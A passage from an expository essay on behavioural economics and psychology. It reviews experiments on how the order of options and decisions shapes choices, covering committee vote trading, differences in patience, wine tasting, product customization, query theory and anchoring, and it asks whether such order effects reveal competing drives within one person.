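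If the members are selfish and think ahead, nothing passes. Two of them lose from the last proposal and have no later vote in which to gain anything, so they reject it. Since conceding earlier can't earn anyone support on the last proposal, no member has a reason to concede on the second, or therefore on the first.

But if all three proposals passed, everyone would gain two points. If only the first two passed, the members who benefit from them would gain four points each and the third member would lose four. Members could therefore gain by trading votes, but they could not communicate or sign a contract, so a trade depended on one member trusting another to return the favour.

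The 225 participants each voted in 12 rounds. Fischbacher and Schudy regrouped them at random after every round, so no one could build a reputation. In some sessions a computer chose the order of the proposals, and in others a member acting as chair did. In open ballots members saw how the others had voted, while in secret ballots they saw only whether each proposal had passed.

The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that would cost them two points.

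| Ballot and agenda | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Secret ballot, chair's order | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Open ballot, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Open ballot, chair's order | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Generosity alone would not explain this pattern. Each proposal adds two points to the committee's total, so a member who cared only about the total would support all three regardless of their order. Random mistakes should not favour early proposals either. Members could have grown less generous with each vote, but the open ballots suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

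In those ballots, the member who gained from the first proposal supported the second 4.8 per cent of the time if the second proposal's beneficiary had voted against the first, compared with between 39 and 48 per cent, depending on who had set the agenda, if the beneficiary had voted for it. For the third proposal, the corresponding figures were 2.6 per cent and between 25 and 44 per cent. Support for a proposal therefore depended on how its beneficiary had voted on another, which indicates that members were exchanging votes.

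The secret ballots changed the incentives but not the proposals. When the order was random, a member who stood to gain from the second proposal could expect to lose 0.31 points by supporting the first in a secret ballot, but to gain 1.15 points by doing so in an open one. Such members supported the first proposal 47 per cent of the time in secret ballots and 79 per cent in open ones. Some were evidently willing to take the risk even when they could expect to lose points on average.

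Chairs put their own proposals first in 61 per cent of rounds, second in 31 per cent and last in 8 per cent, and they put them first more often as the session went on. Members whose proposals came last sometimes retaliated. In secret ballots, they supported the first proposal 48 per cent of the time if it benefited an ordinary member but only 19 per cent of the time if it benefited the chair. In open ballots, where the chair could see how each member voted, the rates were 76 and 60 per cent. The retaliation didn't stop chairs from favouring themselves.

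These deals did not need a binding contract, so promises between drives might not need enforcement either, if the drives are inclined to return favours. But members could trade only because they knew who wanted what. Fischbacher and Schudy cite an experiment by the economist Alessandra Casella in which preferences were private and ballots secret. The chairs in that experiment used the agenda to signal their priorities, and members had little room to trade.

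Trading can also leave a committee worse off. In *Reciprocity and resistance to comprehensive reform* (2013), Fischbacher and Schudy let committees vote on a package of reforms that was efficient as a whole. When ballots were open, members often rejected it, apparently because they hoped to join a coalition that would pass only the parts that suited them. So a committee that bargains, like one that doesn't, can reject something that would benefit all its members.

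### The same decision many times

A committee's choices may also change when it faces the same decision again. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports experiments in which members with relatively fixed preferences made only one decision, by majority vote. The core, here meaning an option that no majority would vote to replace, was the best predictor of their choice. Even when no such option existed, the results were less erratic than some theories suggested.

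Fiorina and Plott calculated that a different rule for ending the meeting would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in their first series, assuming that members behaved the same way under it. Under that rule, used in some other researchers' experiments, the meeting ended as soon as a proposal had beaten five others.

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees decide repeatedly using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences. The results moved away from the core over the course of the experiment, although each member's preferences stayed fixed. Whether a core existed had no noticeable effect.

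The drift away from the core could come from vote trading, since repetition gives members a chance to compensate each other. It could also come from members starting to care more about fairness. Some of Fiorina and Plott's members had already pleaded for a result closer to what they wanted, even though they were making only one decision. To show that members traded votes, an experimenter would have to find that particular concessions depended on getting particular concessions in return.

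An individual's choices may also drift, but they are harder to interpret. Sauermann could hold each committee member's preferences fixed, whereas a guest who gets the same tray every evening may simply grow tired of chocolate.

### Members who differ in patience

A committee can also be inconsistent merely because its members value the future differently. Suppose Ann values a benefit a year away at 90 per cent of the same benefit today, and Ben values it at 50 per cent. Each applies their own discount again for every further year. They share every benefit and choose the option with the higher average value for the pair.

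Ann and Ben can have 10 units of benefit today or 14 in a year. The later benefit is worth 12.6 to Ann, who would wait, and 7 to Ben, who would not. The average is 9.8, so they take the 10 today.

Now suppose they are choosing between 10 units in one year and 14 in two. The 10 units are worth 9 to Ann and 5 to Ben, an average of 7. The 14 are worth 11.34 to Ann and 3.5 to Ben, an average of 7.42. They plan to wait, but after a year they face the first choice again and take the 10. They do this even though neither has changed their mind, because benefits far in the future matter so little to Ben that Ann's view carries more weight in decisions about them. Ben's influence returns as the benefits get closer.

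In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove that if committee members differ at all in how they discount the future, every method of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent, unless it makes one member a dictator or sometimes picks an option when everyone would be better off with another. They also prove that non-dictatorial voting produces intransitive choices, which don't follow a single ranking.

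Differences in patience alone can produce a Condorcet cycle, as in this three-person example. The table gives each plan's benefits in three successive years. One member values all three years equally, another values each year half as much as the one before, and the third cares only about the present year.

| Plan | Benefits by year | Value to the patient member | Value to the member who halves | Value to the present-minded member |
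|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 9, 18 | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| B | 13, 0, 24 | 37 | 19 | 13 |
| C | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 21 | 12 |

Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so under sincere voting the plan that enters the voting last wins. Everyone wants more benefit in every year they care about, so the order effect comes only from differences in their patience.

Jackson and Yariv's slides for an earlier talk, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2012), list "multiple motives within an agent" alongside committees, firms and households as possible cases of collective choice. So someone who plans to save next year but spends when next year comes might resemble Ann and Ben. But the theorem doesn't show that an inconsistent person has several motives, because a person with only one may also discount the future inconsistently.

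The inconsistency does not require negotiation either. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv 2014) reports experiments in which individual subjects acted as "social planners" for groups. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, giving extra weight to immediate benefits as Ann and Ben do, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. About a third chose as if adding up the members' utilities. A single chooser who weighs several interests by a fixed formula can therefore produce the same inconsistency.

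Real groups can also be more consistent than the people in them. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* reports an experiment in which individuals were impatient and inconsistent but groups were patient and highly consistent. Group members told each other how they intended to vote before deciding, which helped them converge. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns fixed ways of combining preferences that remain different, but it means that consistent behaviour is weak evidence against there being several decision-makers.

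### Looking for the same signs in one person

An experimenter can look for most of these patterns in one person. She can group the options differently, present an offer earlier, repeat the same choice many times, or ask about the same pair of benefits at different distances in time. But a person can show each of these effects without any internal bargaining. Noise makes some agendas matter, a switching cost favours early options, tastes change with repetition, and people may discount the future inconsistently.

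A linked series of offers would be a better test of vote trading. Suppose the host tells the guest he will make three offers, each of which strongly pleases one of her drives and slightly displeases the other two. She can accept any number of them. If her drives trade support as Fischbacher and Schudy's members did, she should accept an offer more often when it comes early, and less often when the host says it is the last.

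Complementarity could also make her more willing to accept chocolate if a healthy offer will follow, because she might like the two together. But if she knows all the offers in advance and cares only about the final combination, their order shouldn't matter. So if early offers have an advantage that disappears when there are no later ones, that would favour vote trading over complementarity. The host would still have to postpone the eating until after the last offer, which she might otherwise refuse because she was full.

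Some of the strongest evidence from committees has no equivalent in one person. Fischbacher and Schudy could see who had supported whom, compare open ballots with secret ones, pay members separately, and regroup them after every round. An experimenter can't reward a guest's taste for salt separately from the same guest's taste for sweet things, or move it to a different guest for the next round. Even if the guest's drives did vote, the experimenter would see only whether the guest accepted each offer.

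## Experiments that change the order of options for one person

A host can't pay the guest's drives separately, but he can control the order of her options exactly. Researchers have varied the order of watches, wines, suits and imaginary nightclubs, usually to study marketing or tasting rather than inner conflict, so their experiments seldom include the extra conditions in the table of predictions, such as a delay or a change in the strength of one drive. Some of the results are still evidence against some of the accounts.

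### Choosing a group before an option

In 1979, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath studied how people choose when they must pick a group of options before choosing within it. Their predictions came from the hierarchical elimination model, which applies when the features of the options form a tree. As Hauser describes the model, the chooser starts at the top of the tree, picks a branch with a probability proportional to the total value of the features on it, and repeats this at each fork until one option remains. Tversky and Sattath found that the model fitted choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey.

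Suppose the guest thinks of chocolate and crisps as treats. She values being a treat at 2, the taste of chocolate at 2, the taste of crisps at 1 and the apple at 3. Left to herself, she picks the treats with probability 5/8 and then chocolate with probability 2/3. If the host first asks "a treat or the apple?", her chances of picking each option stay the same, because she already chooses in that order. A question that groups one of the treats with the apple changes her chances. In the table, the chance of picking a group is the sum of its members' chances, a method Hauser used, following Tversky and Sattath.

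| First question | Chocolate | Crisps | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or "a treat or the apple?" | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| "Crisps, or one of the others?" | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| "Chocolate, or one of the others?" | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Under the summing assumption, a snack in a group of its own has the same chance of being chosen as it had on the full tray, whatever the guest's values are. This is because a group of one is as likely to be picked as its only member, and picking the group settles the choice. An experimenter can therefore test the assumption by moving an option into a group of its own.

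In *Experiments in Constrained Choice* (Kahn, Moore and Glazer, 1987), people also had to choose between groups first. The results conflicted with preference trees and similar models, as the same researchers acknowledged in *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice* (Glazer, Kahn and Moore, 1991). They attributed the discrepancy to a bias against options that stand alone, and the models predicted choices better when adjusted for this bias. If such a bias halved the weight the guest gave to chocolate in a group of its own, her chance of choosing it would fall from 42 to 26 per cent.

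An experiment that Bown, Read and Summers published in 2003 supports the same conclusion. According to *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #595*, participants first chose a direction to walk in and then, if there was more than one nightclub that way, chose a club. Club Diesel cost more than Club Cherish but was more enjoyable. Club Atom was as enjoyable as Diesel but cost more, so nobody had a reason to prefer it to Diesel. Participants were more likely to pick Diesel or Cherish when Atom lay in the same direction than when that club stood alone. The letter belongs to a replication planned by Chan and Feldman. Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews studies before data collection, accepted their plan in 2024.

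Noise of the Luce kind can't explain a bias against lone options, since a top-down agenda leaves Luce choosers unaffected. Drives that vote on groups don't explain it either, even though the medium fleet in the flying-club example also lost when it stood alone, because Atom gives such drives no reason to walk towards Diesel. A drive that votes for the group containing its favourite gains nothing from Atom, and a drive that votes against the group containing its least favourite might be put off by it. If a drive averages the clubs in each direction, Atom lowers the average for Diesel's direction.

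A single chooser could easily prefer the direction with two clubs, because one might be full or worse than described, and a second club nearby would then be useful. Even without such doubts, she may keep her options open out of habit, which usually serves her well. An experimenter could test the first explanation by guaranteeing that every club is open and exactly as described. If she still preferred the pair, her preference would look more like a habit, but it could still be explained without a second drive.

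### Comparing pairs before choosing from three

Simonson, Nowlis and Lemon (1993), in *The Effect of Local Consideration Sets on Global Choice Between Lower Price and Higher Quality*, asked some people to choose from each pair of three products that differed in price and quality, and then from all three together. Others chose only from all three. The people who had compared pairs were more likely to choose the cheapest product.

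The final choice matters most in this design because everyone makes it from the same three products. New noise in each comparison can't make the groups differ in that choice, since the earlier comparisons eliminate nothing. Forgetting can't either, since all three products are in view. A fixed utility function without ties would give the same answer in both groups. If the effect is real, something from the earlier comparisons must carry over to the final choice.

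The researchers also found two effects of grouping products when people were not asked to make earlier choices. A cheap, low-quality brand did better when each display held several models of one brand than when each held comparable models of different brands. People also became more likely to choose one of the better-equipped models when the products were shown in two groups, each pairing a better-equipped model of a low-quality brand with a basic model of a high-quality brand. Together, seven studies supported all these predictions.

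Watkins (2006), in *The Effect of Paired Comparisons on Triple Choice Sets*, a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, describes the original paired-comparison experiments in more detail. The participants were marketing students in class and visitors to a science museum, who received two dollars each. Across watches, compact disc players and credit cards, the cheapest option's share was 15 percentage points higher among people who had compared pairs first. Brennan and Laafai, also in New Zealand, had already repeated the design and found no systematic effect.

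Watkins interviewed 444 people on shopping streets in the Taranaki region in 2005. He showed them watches and toasters on a computer screen, but let them handle and write with real pens. Each person in the paired condition made four choices, three from pairs and one from the full set. In the first three experiments, the first pair was always the cheapest and the most expensive product. In the fourth, which used the watches again, the first pair always included the middle-priced watch.

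| Experiment | People | Share of the cheapest option after pairs | Share without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 244 | 51% | 51% |
| Toasters | 244 | 32% | 24% |
| Pens | 284 | 23% | 24% |
| Watches, middle price in the first pair | 200 | 34% | 50% |

None of the differences in the first three experiments was statistically significant. In their pooled data, people chose the cheapest option about 2 points more often after pairs. If we ignore Watkins's weights and treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 7 points. This rules out an average effect of 15 points for these products, but not one of 5.

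The fourth experiment had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Comparing the watches in pairs made people less likely to choose the cheapest, a Casio, and more likely to choose the most expensive, a Seiko, whose share rose from 21 to 36 per cent. Watkins had weighted the answers to balance the groups by gender, income and age, but the reversal also appears in the unweighted data, where the Casio's share was 40 per cent after pairs and 60 per cent otherwise.

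Most of these comparisons aren't strictly tests of order, because one group makes three choices that the other never makes. The two watch experiments come closer. People in their paired conditions saw the same pairs and then the same three watches, but in a different order in each experiment. In the first experiment 51 per cent of them chose the Casio, and in the fourth 34 per cent did. Among people who saw only the full set, the figures were 51 and 50 per cent.

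Watkins had expected the new order to help the cheapest watch, so he had no ready explanation for the reversal. He suggested that the first pair might affect how people made the later comparisons. The cheapest and most expensive watches were $60 apart, but the middle one was only $30 from either. He also noted that after pairs, people chose the three watches nearly equally often, as if they had been guessing. Since he found the reversal in only one experiment, someone would need to repeat it before anyone could have much confidence in an explanation.

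He concluded that the original result was probably an aberration, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Only the watches appeared in both studies, and he set their prices twice as far apart in dollars. His more expensive products also weren't clearly better in quality. When people ranked the watches in the first experiment by quality, only 45 per cent put the Casio lowest, while 59 per cent ranked the middle-priced Citizen highest. Results for smaller groups were erratic. Among people aged 18 to 35, comparing pairs raised the cheapest toaster's share from 12 to 44 per cent but lowered the cheapest watch's share from 69 to 40 per cent in the fourth experiment. With so many subgroups, a few large differences are likely to arise by chance.

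If either effect held up, the anchoring account would fit it best, because it allows an early comparison to affect a choice even when all the options are back in view. A switching cost could explain the effect only if people came to treat a watch they had picked from a pair as already theirs. Bargaining between two selves of the kind de Clippel and Eliaz describe wouldn't explain it, since the selves would bargain over the final three watches in the same way whether or not they had seen pairs. Comparing prices might strengthen a thrifty drive, but it might just as plausibly lead a single chooser to give prices more weight.

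### Tasting one wine after another

Earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether the first or last option has the advantage when people examine options one at a time and choose at the end. Several tasting studies found an advantage for the first, while studies of juries and figure skating judges found one for the last. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice*, suspected that both positions could have an advantage, depending on the length of the series and the taster's expertise.

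In one experiment, 142 people in Ontario each tasted a series of two, three, four or five small glasses of wine. They had about 25 seconds for each glass and a ten-second pause before the next, and named a favourite at the end. They expected different wines made from the same variety of grape, but every glass in a series held the same wine.

In series of every length, people chose the first wine more often than the second or third. The test statistic for the two-wine series implies that 22 of the 32 tasters preferred the first. In the series of four and five, the last wine also did better than the two or three before it.

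According to a questionnaire, 73 tasters knew little about wine and 69 knew more. Both groups favored the first wine, but only the more knowledgeable tasters also favored the last, and only in the longer series. The subgroups tasting a series of a given length were small, some with as few as 13 people.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain the pattern as a series of pairwise comparisons. The first wine starts as the favourite. The taster compares each new wine with her memory of the current favourite and keeps whichever seems better. The favourite has an advantage, so a new wine replaces it only 30 per cent of the time.

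Under this rule, the first wine in a series of five must win four comparisons to be chosen, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24. The second must beat the first and then win three more, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.10. The last must win only one, with probability 0.30. The next table compares the rule with pure noise, under which each of two identical wines wins a comparison half the time.

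| Wines in the series | Pure noise: first wine | Pure noise: last wine | Favourite has an advantage: first wine | Favourite has an advantage: last wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Noise alone can therefore explain an advantage for the last wine but not for the first. The advantage of the current favourite works like a switching cost, although the tasters only had to change their opinion to switch.

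The researchers improve the model's fit by assuming that tasters are more likely to keep a favourite they tasted later in the series. In each comparison, the taster keeps a favourite tasted third with probability 0.75 and one tasted fourth with probability 0.80. This lowers the last wine's predicted share in a series of five from 30 to 26 per cent. The researchers report an almost perfect fit, except that the model predicts a small advantage for the last of three wines among knowledgeable tasters, which they didn't observe. But they chose these probabilities after seeing the results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

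The last wine had no advantage among less knowledgeable tasters. The researchers suggest that these tasters made the later comparisons less thoroughly, perhaps because remembering several wines was too demanding, but they didn't test this directly. The experiment also doesn't show why the first wine did well. People may pay more attention to it, or expect the first of a series to be the best. Their palates may also become less sensitive, so that identical wines taste different. This would resemble satiation, and a fixed utility function over tastes could account for it.

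Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload*, found that favouring the current pick can also worsen choices between options that do differ. They split large sets of options into smaller groups. A bottom-up tournament improved people's decisions, but comparing each new group with the best option so far didn't, because people were too inclined to keep what they had already picked.

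Conflict between drives can hardly have caused the tasters' order effect. If each drive judged only the wine, all of them would be indifferent between identical glasses and would have nothing to vote on, veto or trade. An order effect of this size can therefore arise without such conflict. If an experimenter found a similar advantage for the first option among chocolate, crisps and apples, attributing it to bargaining would require showing that it was larger than the advantage of coming first among identical chocolates.

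### Deciding on one feature after another

People also choose in sequence when they design a single product. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) changed the order in which people chose the features of made-to-measure suits and new cars. They ran one framed field experiment, in which people do a realistic task knowing they are being studied, and two natural field experiments, in which people go about their ordinary business unaware of the study.

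The order affected the design of the suits, and the design and price of the cars people bought. It did so by changing how likely people were to accept the default, the option the firm had already selected for each feature.

The researchers were testing models in which a product's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features. If a suit's utility is u(fabric) + u(lining) + u(buttons), the customer can pick the best fabric, lining and buttons separately, and she will get the same suit whatever order she chooses them in. This is still true with prices if the suit's price is the sum of its features' prices and she doesn't run out of money. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), a conference abstract about the project, adds that order could matter even when people could go back and change any decision.

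The abstract attributes the effect to mental depletion. People look for an option that is good enough, and judging each option uses up a limited mental resource. They spend this resource as if the present decision were nearly the last, although they can see that more will follow. If they begin with the features that have the most options, they tire early and then accept the defaults, even for features with few options. Starting with the simple features should leave them enough energy for the complicated ones.

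Suppose a tailor's customer can consider 70 options before she tires. The tailor offers 60 fabrics, 20 linings, 5 kinds of button and 5 collars. If he shows her the fabrics first, she studies all 60 and has energy for only 10 linings. She may take the default lining, and she will certainly take the default buttons and collar. If he begins with the collars and buttons and then shows her the linings, she still has energy for 40 fabrics, which is probably enough to find one she likes. A tailor who knew this could show the fabrics first and set expensive defaults for everything else.

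This account borrows from the theory that self-control, like a muscle, tires with use and recovers with rest. Psychologists have since come to doubt that theory. In two large replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, dozens of laboratories tested whether exerting self-control weakens it afterwards and found effects close to zero. The laboratories didn't test whether comparing dozens of fabrics makes people more likely to accept a default, so their results don't contradict the order effect in the field experiments, but they make depletion a less convincing explanation for it. The customers might instead have become bored or wanted to save time.

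Whatever the exact cause, the closest account in the table of predictions is the one based on memory and limited effort. A break between decisions should make the order effect larger if the customer forgets what she has seen, but smaller if she is tired or bored. In both cases, her scores for fabrics and buttons can stay fixed.

Drives that traded support might also get their way on early features and lose interest in later ones, much as Fischbacher and Schudy's committee members gave less support to later proposals. Without further assumptions, that pattern should appear whichever features come first. Under the depletion account, people should accept more defaults late in the sequence mainly when the features with many options come first. An experimenter could compare the two accounts by giving every feature the same number of options. Any decline due to vote trading would then depend only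 on a feature's position, and telling people that no decisions remained after the present one should weaken support for the present feature. Tiredness would also cause a decline, but the announcement shouldn't make it worse.

The order of decisions can affect more than the use of defaults. Levav, Reinholtz and Lin studied people who shop for several products in one trip, such as a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and found that the order affects how they search for each product, according to *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012). In the experiments in *The effect of decision order on purchase quantity decisions* (2010), consumers chose larger quantities when they decided on the flavour or brand before the size.

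A short-sighted chooser with one utility function can produce this last result, though one might also interpret it as a struggle between appetite and restraint in which thinking about a flavour first helps appetite win. Suppose the guest scores bars of milk and mint chocolate as follows.

| | Large bar | Small bar |
|---|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | 8 | 6 |
| Mint chocolate | 1 | 4 |

If the host asks about flavour first, she chooses milk chocolate and then the large bar. If he asks about size first and she averages over the flavours, the small bar scores 5 and the large one 4.5, so she chooses the small bar and then milk chocolate. Her scores are the same in both cases, and she would avoid the mistake by thinking one step ahead. The researchers found that order had a smaller effect when consumers explicitly considered putting off their decisions. That would make sense if considering a delay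 led them to think about the whole purchase, though the delay might also give a restraining drive time to influence the choice.

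## Tests of memory, anchoring and attention as causes

In the experiments with watches, wines and suits, researchers changed the order of options or decisions and then had to work out why it mattered. In other experiments, researchers started from a suspected cause. They changed the order in which people search their memories, showed them a meaningless number before they named a price, or tracked which feature of a food affects a choice first. If such a cause shifts a choice while the options stay the same, it may explain an order effect without any conflict between drives.

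### The order in which people look for reasons

Query theory concerns how people work out what something is worth to them. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. According to the theory, people value a thing by silently asking themselves a series of questions, or queries, such as "Why should I keep it?" and "Why should I sell it?" They answer one query at a time from memory, beginning with the one that favours the status quo. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, so the first query brings up more reasons than the second, and the valuation leans towards the status quo.

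*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) applied the theory to patience. People usually demand a lot to wait for something they were about to receive, but give up much less to receive something sooner. In the first experiment, the researchers told half of 176 volunteers that they might get a $50 gift certificate that day and could exchange it for a larger one in three months. They told the other half that they might get a $75 certificate in three months and could exchange it for a smaller one that day. One volunteer received a certificate.

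The researchers measured patience with a yearly discount factor. If x₁ today is worth as much to someone as x₂ in three months, her discount factor is

δ = (x₁/x₂)⁴,

because a year contains four periods of three months. A factor of 1 means that she doesn't mind waiting, and lower factors mean less patience. The average was 0.34 among people who could delay their certificate and 0.57 among those who could bring it forward. Someone with a factor of 0.34 would want about $65 in three months in place of $50 today. Someone with a factor of 0.57 would accept about $65 today in place of $75 in three months.

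Before choosing, the volunteers typed their thoughts. People who could delay tended to begin with reasons for having the certificate now, and these made up 39 per cent of their thoughts, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. The thoughts predicted how patient each person was, but controlling for them reduced the estimated difference between the groups by only about a quarter.

In the second experiment, 112 other people listed their reasons for each side separately, half in the order that the first experiment had suggested was natural and half in the opposite order. The dollar amounts in the table are what someone with the average discount factor would require.

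| Offer | Natural order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| $50 today, or more in three months | δ = 0.28, would wait for about $69 | δ = 0.41, would wait for about $62 |
| $75 in three months, or less today | δ = 0.63, would accept about $67 today | δ = 0.48, would accept about $62 today |

Reversing the order of the queries cut the gap between the two offers from 0.35 to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. The gap did not reverse, although one might expect it to if only the order of the lists mattered. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may also have run through the queries silently in their usual order.

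The second experiment is better evidence than the first because the groups in the first had different amounts of money at stake. Someone with a fixed utility function might discount larger sums less steeply and so seem more patient about the $75 certificate. In the second experiment, people given the same offer differed in patience depending on which list they wrote first. But the groups were small, with roughly 25 to 30 people each.

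People may also list reasons to justify a choice they have already made. In a third experiment, some people chose a certificate and then sorted short sentences by whether others had given them as reasons for a similar decision. Those who could delay were quicker to recognize reasons for having the certificate now, while those who could bring it forward were quicker to recognize reasons for waiting. That fits the theory, but choosing may have brought the matching reasons to mind. The researchers also acknowledge that people may find it hard to switch from one task to another.

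Later work supports the effect of reversing the queries. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, found that reversing them removed the difference between delaying an outcome and bringing it forward, for losses as well as gains. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, studied a well-known problem in which people choose between two programmes to fight an unusual disease, one with a certain result and one a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Changing the arguments people started with weakened this effect.

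*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines the results of 27 papers. Describing a choice in two ways moved people's decisions apart by 0.92 standard deviations when experimenters did not manipulate query order (the order in which people look for reasons), and by 0.39 when they did. Query order therefore seems to cause a good part of these effects, but not all of them.

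### Rectangles shown one at a time

People can also forget the options themselves. In *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, Evans, Holmes and colleagues tested whether such forgetting changes the attraction effect, such as the boost that a worse flat gave to flat B in the earlier example. Fifty students looked for the largest of three rectangles, each shown for one second.

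In the trials that mattered, two of the three rectangles had the same area, but one was tall and the other wide. The third, the decoy, was smaller and would have fitted inside one of them, called the target, but not inside the other, called the competitor. An attraction effect would mean that people picked the target more often than the competitor.

A second experiment with 50 other students used a decoy that would have fitted inside both rectangles, so it favoured neither. The researchers kept the same labels to make the experiments comparable. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students saw all three rectangles side by side. The table gives the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor.

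| Order | One at a time, decoy favours the target | One at a time, decoy favours neither | All at once, from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor, decoy, target | 62% | 64% | 52% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Decoy, target, competitor | 56% | 49% | 66% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 48% | 51% | 37% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 40% | 39% | 62% |
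| All orders combined | 51% | 51% | 53% |

When the rectangles appeared one at a time, the decoy's shape made little difference. If one of the two equal rectangles came first, people tended to choose the other. The wine tasters instead favoured the first glass, so coming first isn't always an advantage. Averaging over the orders hides nearly all of the order effect, because effects of about ten percentage points in each direction cancel out.

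Evans and colleagues explain the results with a model in which evidence for each rectangle accumulates, and the first rectangle whose total reaches a threshold is chosen. Each total grows at a rate that depends on how the rectangle compares with those already shown, with comparisons between similar sizes counting for more. Once a rectangle disappears, its rate is multiplied every second by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5, the rate drops to a half after one second and a quarter after two.

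Evidence for the first rectangle has the longest time to accumulate, but people also have the longest time to forget it. The model therefore favours early rectangles when forgetting is weak and late ones when it is strong. Because the model can fit many patterns, the researchers fitted it to five of the orders at a time and used it to predict the sixth. Its typical error in the first experiment was 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for the best of three simpler models, in which people weighted each rectangle by its position and sometimes ignored the decoy. The forgetting model was best for about half of the participants, so some of the others may have used a simpler rule.

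None of these experiments changed how much people forgot while keeping everything else the same. The researchers inferred forgetting from the fit of the model. The closest to a direct test is the earlier experiment, where people could see all the rectangles throughout and had little to remember. Position still affected their choices, but differently. People favoured the target in three of the four orders that put it next to the decoy, and they favoured the competitor whenever it stood between the other two. The researchers suggest that people find neighbouring rectangles easier to compare. Removing the need to remember may therefore replace one order effect with another, caused by attention.

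The students were only trying to find the largest rectangle, so their choices give no reason to suppose that they had conflicting drives. The results also make it harder to treat the attraction effect as a sign of an inner bargain. The bargain in de Clippel and Eliaz's model doesn't depend on order, so it can't be the whole explanation if order can reverse the effect. People may treat flats differently from rectangles, though, and nobody has shown that forgetting produces the same reversals when people choose between things they want.

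### A meaningless first price

Anchoring experiments change a number that should be irrelevant. In the table of predictions, only the anchoring account predicts that this will have an effect. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known experiments in 2003. They showed 55 business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, compared with about $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

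The students' valuations were still consistent with each other. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a less desirable trackball. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". An arbitrary number sets the general level of someone's prices, and the person then values items sensibly relative to that level.

They also tested order by paying people to listen to unpleasant sounds. Some people first considered a price of 10 cents for one sound, then 50 cents for another and 90 cents for a third. Others considered the same prices in reverse order. Those who began at 90 cents kept demanding more than those who began at 10 cents, even after the prices they were considering had fallen, so the first price had a lasting influence.

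This makes it hard to infer drives from a record of choices. The guest's choices might be perfectly consistent within each day, as if she had one utility function, but the first price she saw that day would determine which function she appeared to have. If she saw a high number on Monday and a low one on Tuesday, an experimenter might conclude that a generous drive had given way to a thrifty one, even though the numbers could be as arbitrary as the last two digits of a social security number and have nothing to do with either drive.

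Attempts to repeat the results have found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak effects on valuations. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments that used unpleasant sounds and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no clear effect on the value of a bottle of wine when people could see that the first price was random. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested.

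These results make anchoring a possible cause of an order effect, but an experimenter should measure it in the same people and with the same goods. If the guest's choices barely respond to a random price, anchoring probably isn't why they respond strongly to the order of the snacks. If the first price is a real offer, the guest may also learn from it what snacks usually cost.

### Trial order and attitudes to risk

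Each question in an experiment may also change how people see the next one, just as a grey square looks darker beside a white one. In *Independent, not irrelevant*, Banavar and Bornstein looked for such effects in three datasets covering 636 people. In these, 56 people chose between gambles, 482 chose between money now and more money later, and 98 chose between a certain sum and a lottery, often without knowing the exact odds. No one learned during the experiment how any gamble had turned out, so they had no wins or losses to react to.

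To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers assumed that people value a probability p of receiving an amount v at p × v^α. Someone with α equal to 1 is indifferent between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $20. Someone with a higher α prefers the gamble, and someone with a lower α prefers the certain $10.

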